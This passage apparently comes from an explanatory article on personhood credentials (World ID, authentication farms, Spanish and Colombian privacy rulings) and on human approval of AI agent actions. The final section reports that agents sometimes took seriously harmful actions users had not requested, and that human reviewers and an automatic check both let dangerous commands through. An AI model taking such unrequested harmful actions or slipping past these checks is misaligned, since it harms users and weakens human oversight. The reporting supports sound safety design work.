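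If personhood credentials become common, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot, especially if one credential can open an unlimited number of accounts. Workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots in a similar way. With a limit of three accounts per person, a network of 10,000 accounts would need at least 3,334 people. Regular renewal would force whoever bought the accounts to find those people again or keep paying them.

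World's own recruitment suggests that people willing to lend their credentials may not be very hard to find. In Colombia it paid thousands of people to have their irises scanned, according to Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*. If a payment persuades someone to have their iris scanned, another might persuade them to lend the credential. The system would still hinder a malicious user who needs thousands of accounts, because recruiting and paying thousands of people is slower and easier to notice than running a script. It would do little to hinder a user who needs only one account.

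### Privacy

Regulators object to World ID mainly because of the iris code. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data there for up to three months and to block the data it already held. The agency had received complaints that the company informed people poorly, scanned minors and made it hard to withdraw consent (AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024)).

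The company planned to return in February 2026 with a new location in Barcelona. In a letter to the agency, it pointed out that it had published the Orb's hardware design, given users custody of their own data and begun to anonymise data as soon as it left the Orb. It also planned to offer services and subscriptions as rewards instead of cryptocurrency tokens. The agency responded with a formal warning, AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026). MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the company postponed the relaunch.

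The warning is preventive, meaning that the plans might break European data protection law, not that the company has broken it. AEPD reasoned that the code appears to identify a person, because the Orb uses it to establish that the person is unique and has not registered before. That would make the code biometric data under European law. AEPD also doubted that users fully control the data on their phones, because they can access it only through the company's app. In its view, the company had not settled in its assessment whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, which involves considering an alternative without biometrics.

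Colombia went further in October 2025, when its data protection authority ordered World to end all processing of personal data in the country and delete the iris codes it had collected. The authority rejected the final appeal in June 2026. It ruled that people can't freely consent to a scan when the offer of money influences their decision. It also held that encrypting or splitting up biometric data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single out an individual (Moss).

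This last point is difficult for any system like World's, because it prevents second registrations by singling out individuals. Better cryptography can protect users by limiting who sees the code and what else they can do with it, but the system still has to recognise an iris it has already registered. The Spanish agency considers it less intrusive, in many settings, to verify someone against data on their own device, as a passkey does. But this only shows that the same user has returned, and that user could still have other accounts.

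Like World, the identity app Yoti is in dispute with the Spanish agency. It is leaving Spain while it appeals a €950,000 fine, according to *Yoti withdrawing ID app from Spain to avoid undermining biometric security* (Burt, 2026).

### Exclusion and power

An issuer can avoid iris scans by relying on government documents, but around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep a credential. This is a good argument for World's approach, since an iris scan requires no papers. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can offer several ways to get a credential, and that websites can reserve it for extra features instead of requiring it for entry. They also suggest that the credential could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity for online transactions.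 Their reply depends on websites keeping the credential optional. If most users have one, a website may treat everyone else as a probable bot, and people who never chose to enrol will find it harder to be heard.

Control over the credentials is also a form of power. A hostile government could deny them to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create false ones for its own use. A website's mistakes would also matter more, because a user it wrongly suspended could no longer start again with a new account. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, asks who controls the proof that we are human, for what purposes and with what guarantees. Its policy coordinator argues that technology companies convert personal data into other kinds of information partly to make it easier to evade data protection authorities (Derechos Digitales' *The iris business in Latin America* (2026)).

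Adler and colleagues raise most of these dangers themselves and propose independent audits, open-source software and a choice of issuers. Unlinkability is the strongest protection, because it relies on mathematics rather than on an issuer's good behaviour. A choice of issuers is weaker, because even five competing issuers give users little protection if the largest websites accept only one of them. But unlinkability covers only the credential. Websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest one could ask users to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential.

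### Approving without reading

A person can pass all of these checks and still pay no attention, like a driver who holds the wheel while reading. AI agents make this common, because many of them ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than individual commands.

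Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a programming task in a test environment, one of each tester's permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

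An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Data from real sessions also favored auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

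Older research on computer warnings also found that attention fades quickly. In a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. People still heed many warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. They clicked past less than a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Design and frequency seem to affect how often people ignore warnings, so the 97% figure is not fixed.

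Many users also turn off the requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off (Anthropic). This is a familiar kind of careless misuse, since these users want to finish their work and the check interrupts them dozens or hundreds of times a day. South expects the problem to grow as agents multiply and users face thousands of requests.

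The agent could instead ask the user only about actions that are damaging or hard to undo. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and three of them are irreversible, such as deleting a database. If it asks about every step, a dangerous request may arrive after 50 routine ones, and testers at that point caught about 5% of dangerous requests. If it asks about only the three, the user will have seen few requests beforehand, like testers near the start of the experiment, who caught about 17%. Most dangerous requests would still get through at that rate, so the remaining requests also have to be easier to judge. For example, the agent could name the database and state that it has no backup, rather than show the user a line of code.

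The system also needs a way to decide when to ask a person for approval. A fixed rule, such as asking before any payment above £50, is predictable, but an agent could still make ten payments of £49 without asking. An AI model can judge the context but will sometimes let a dangerous step through without asking, as auto mode did with 11% of the commands in the experiment. Broad permission given in advance carries a similar risk, and South notes that it conflicts with the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs. Designers can reduce the damage from these errors by making more actions reversible, for example by having the agent move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.
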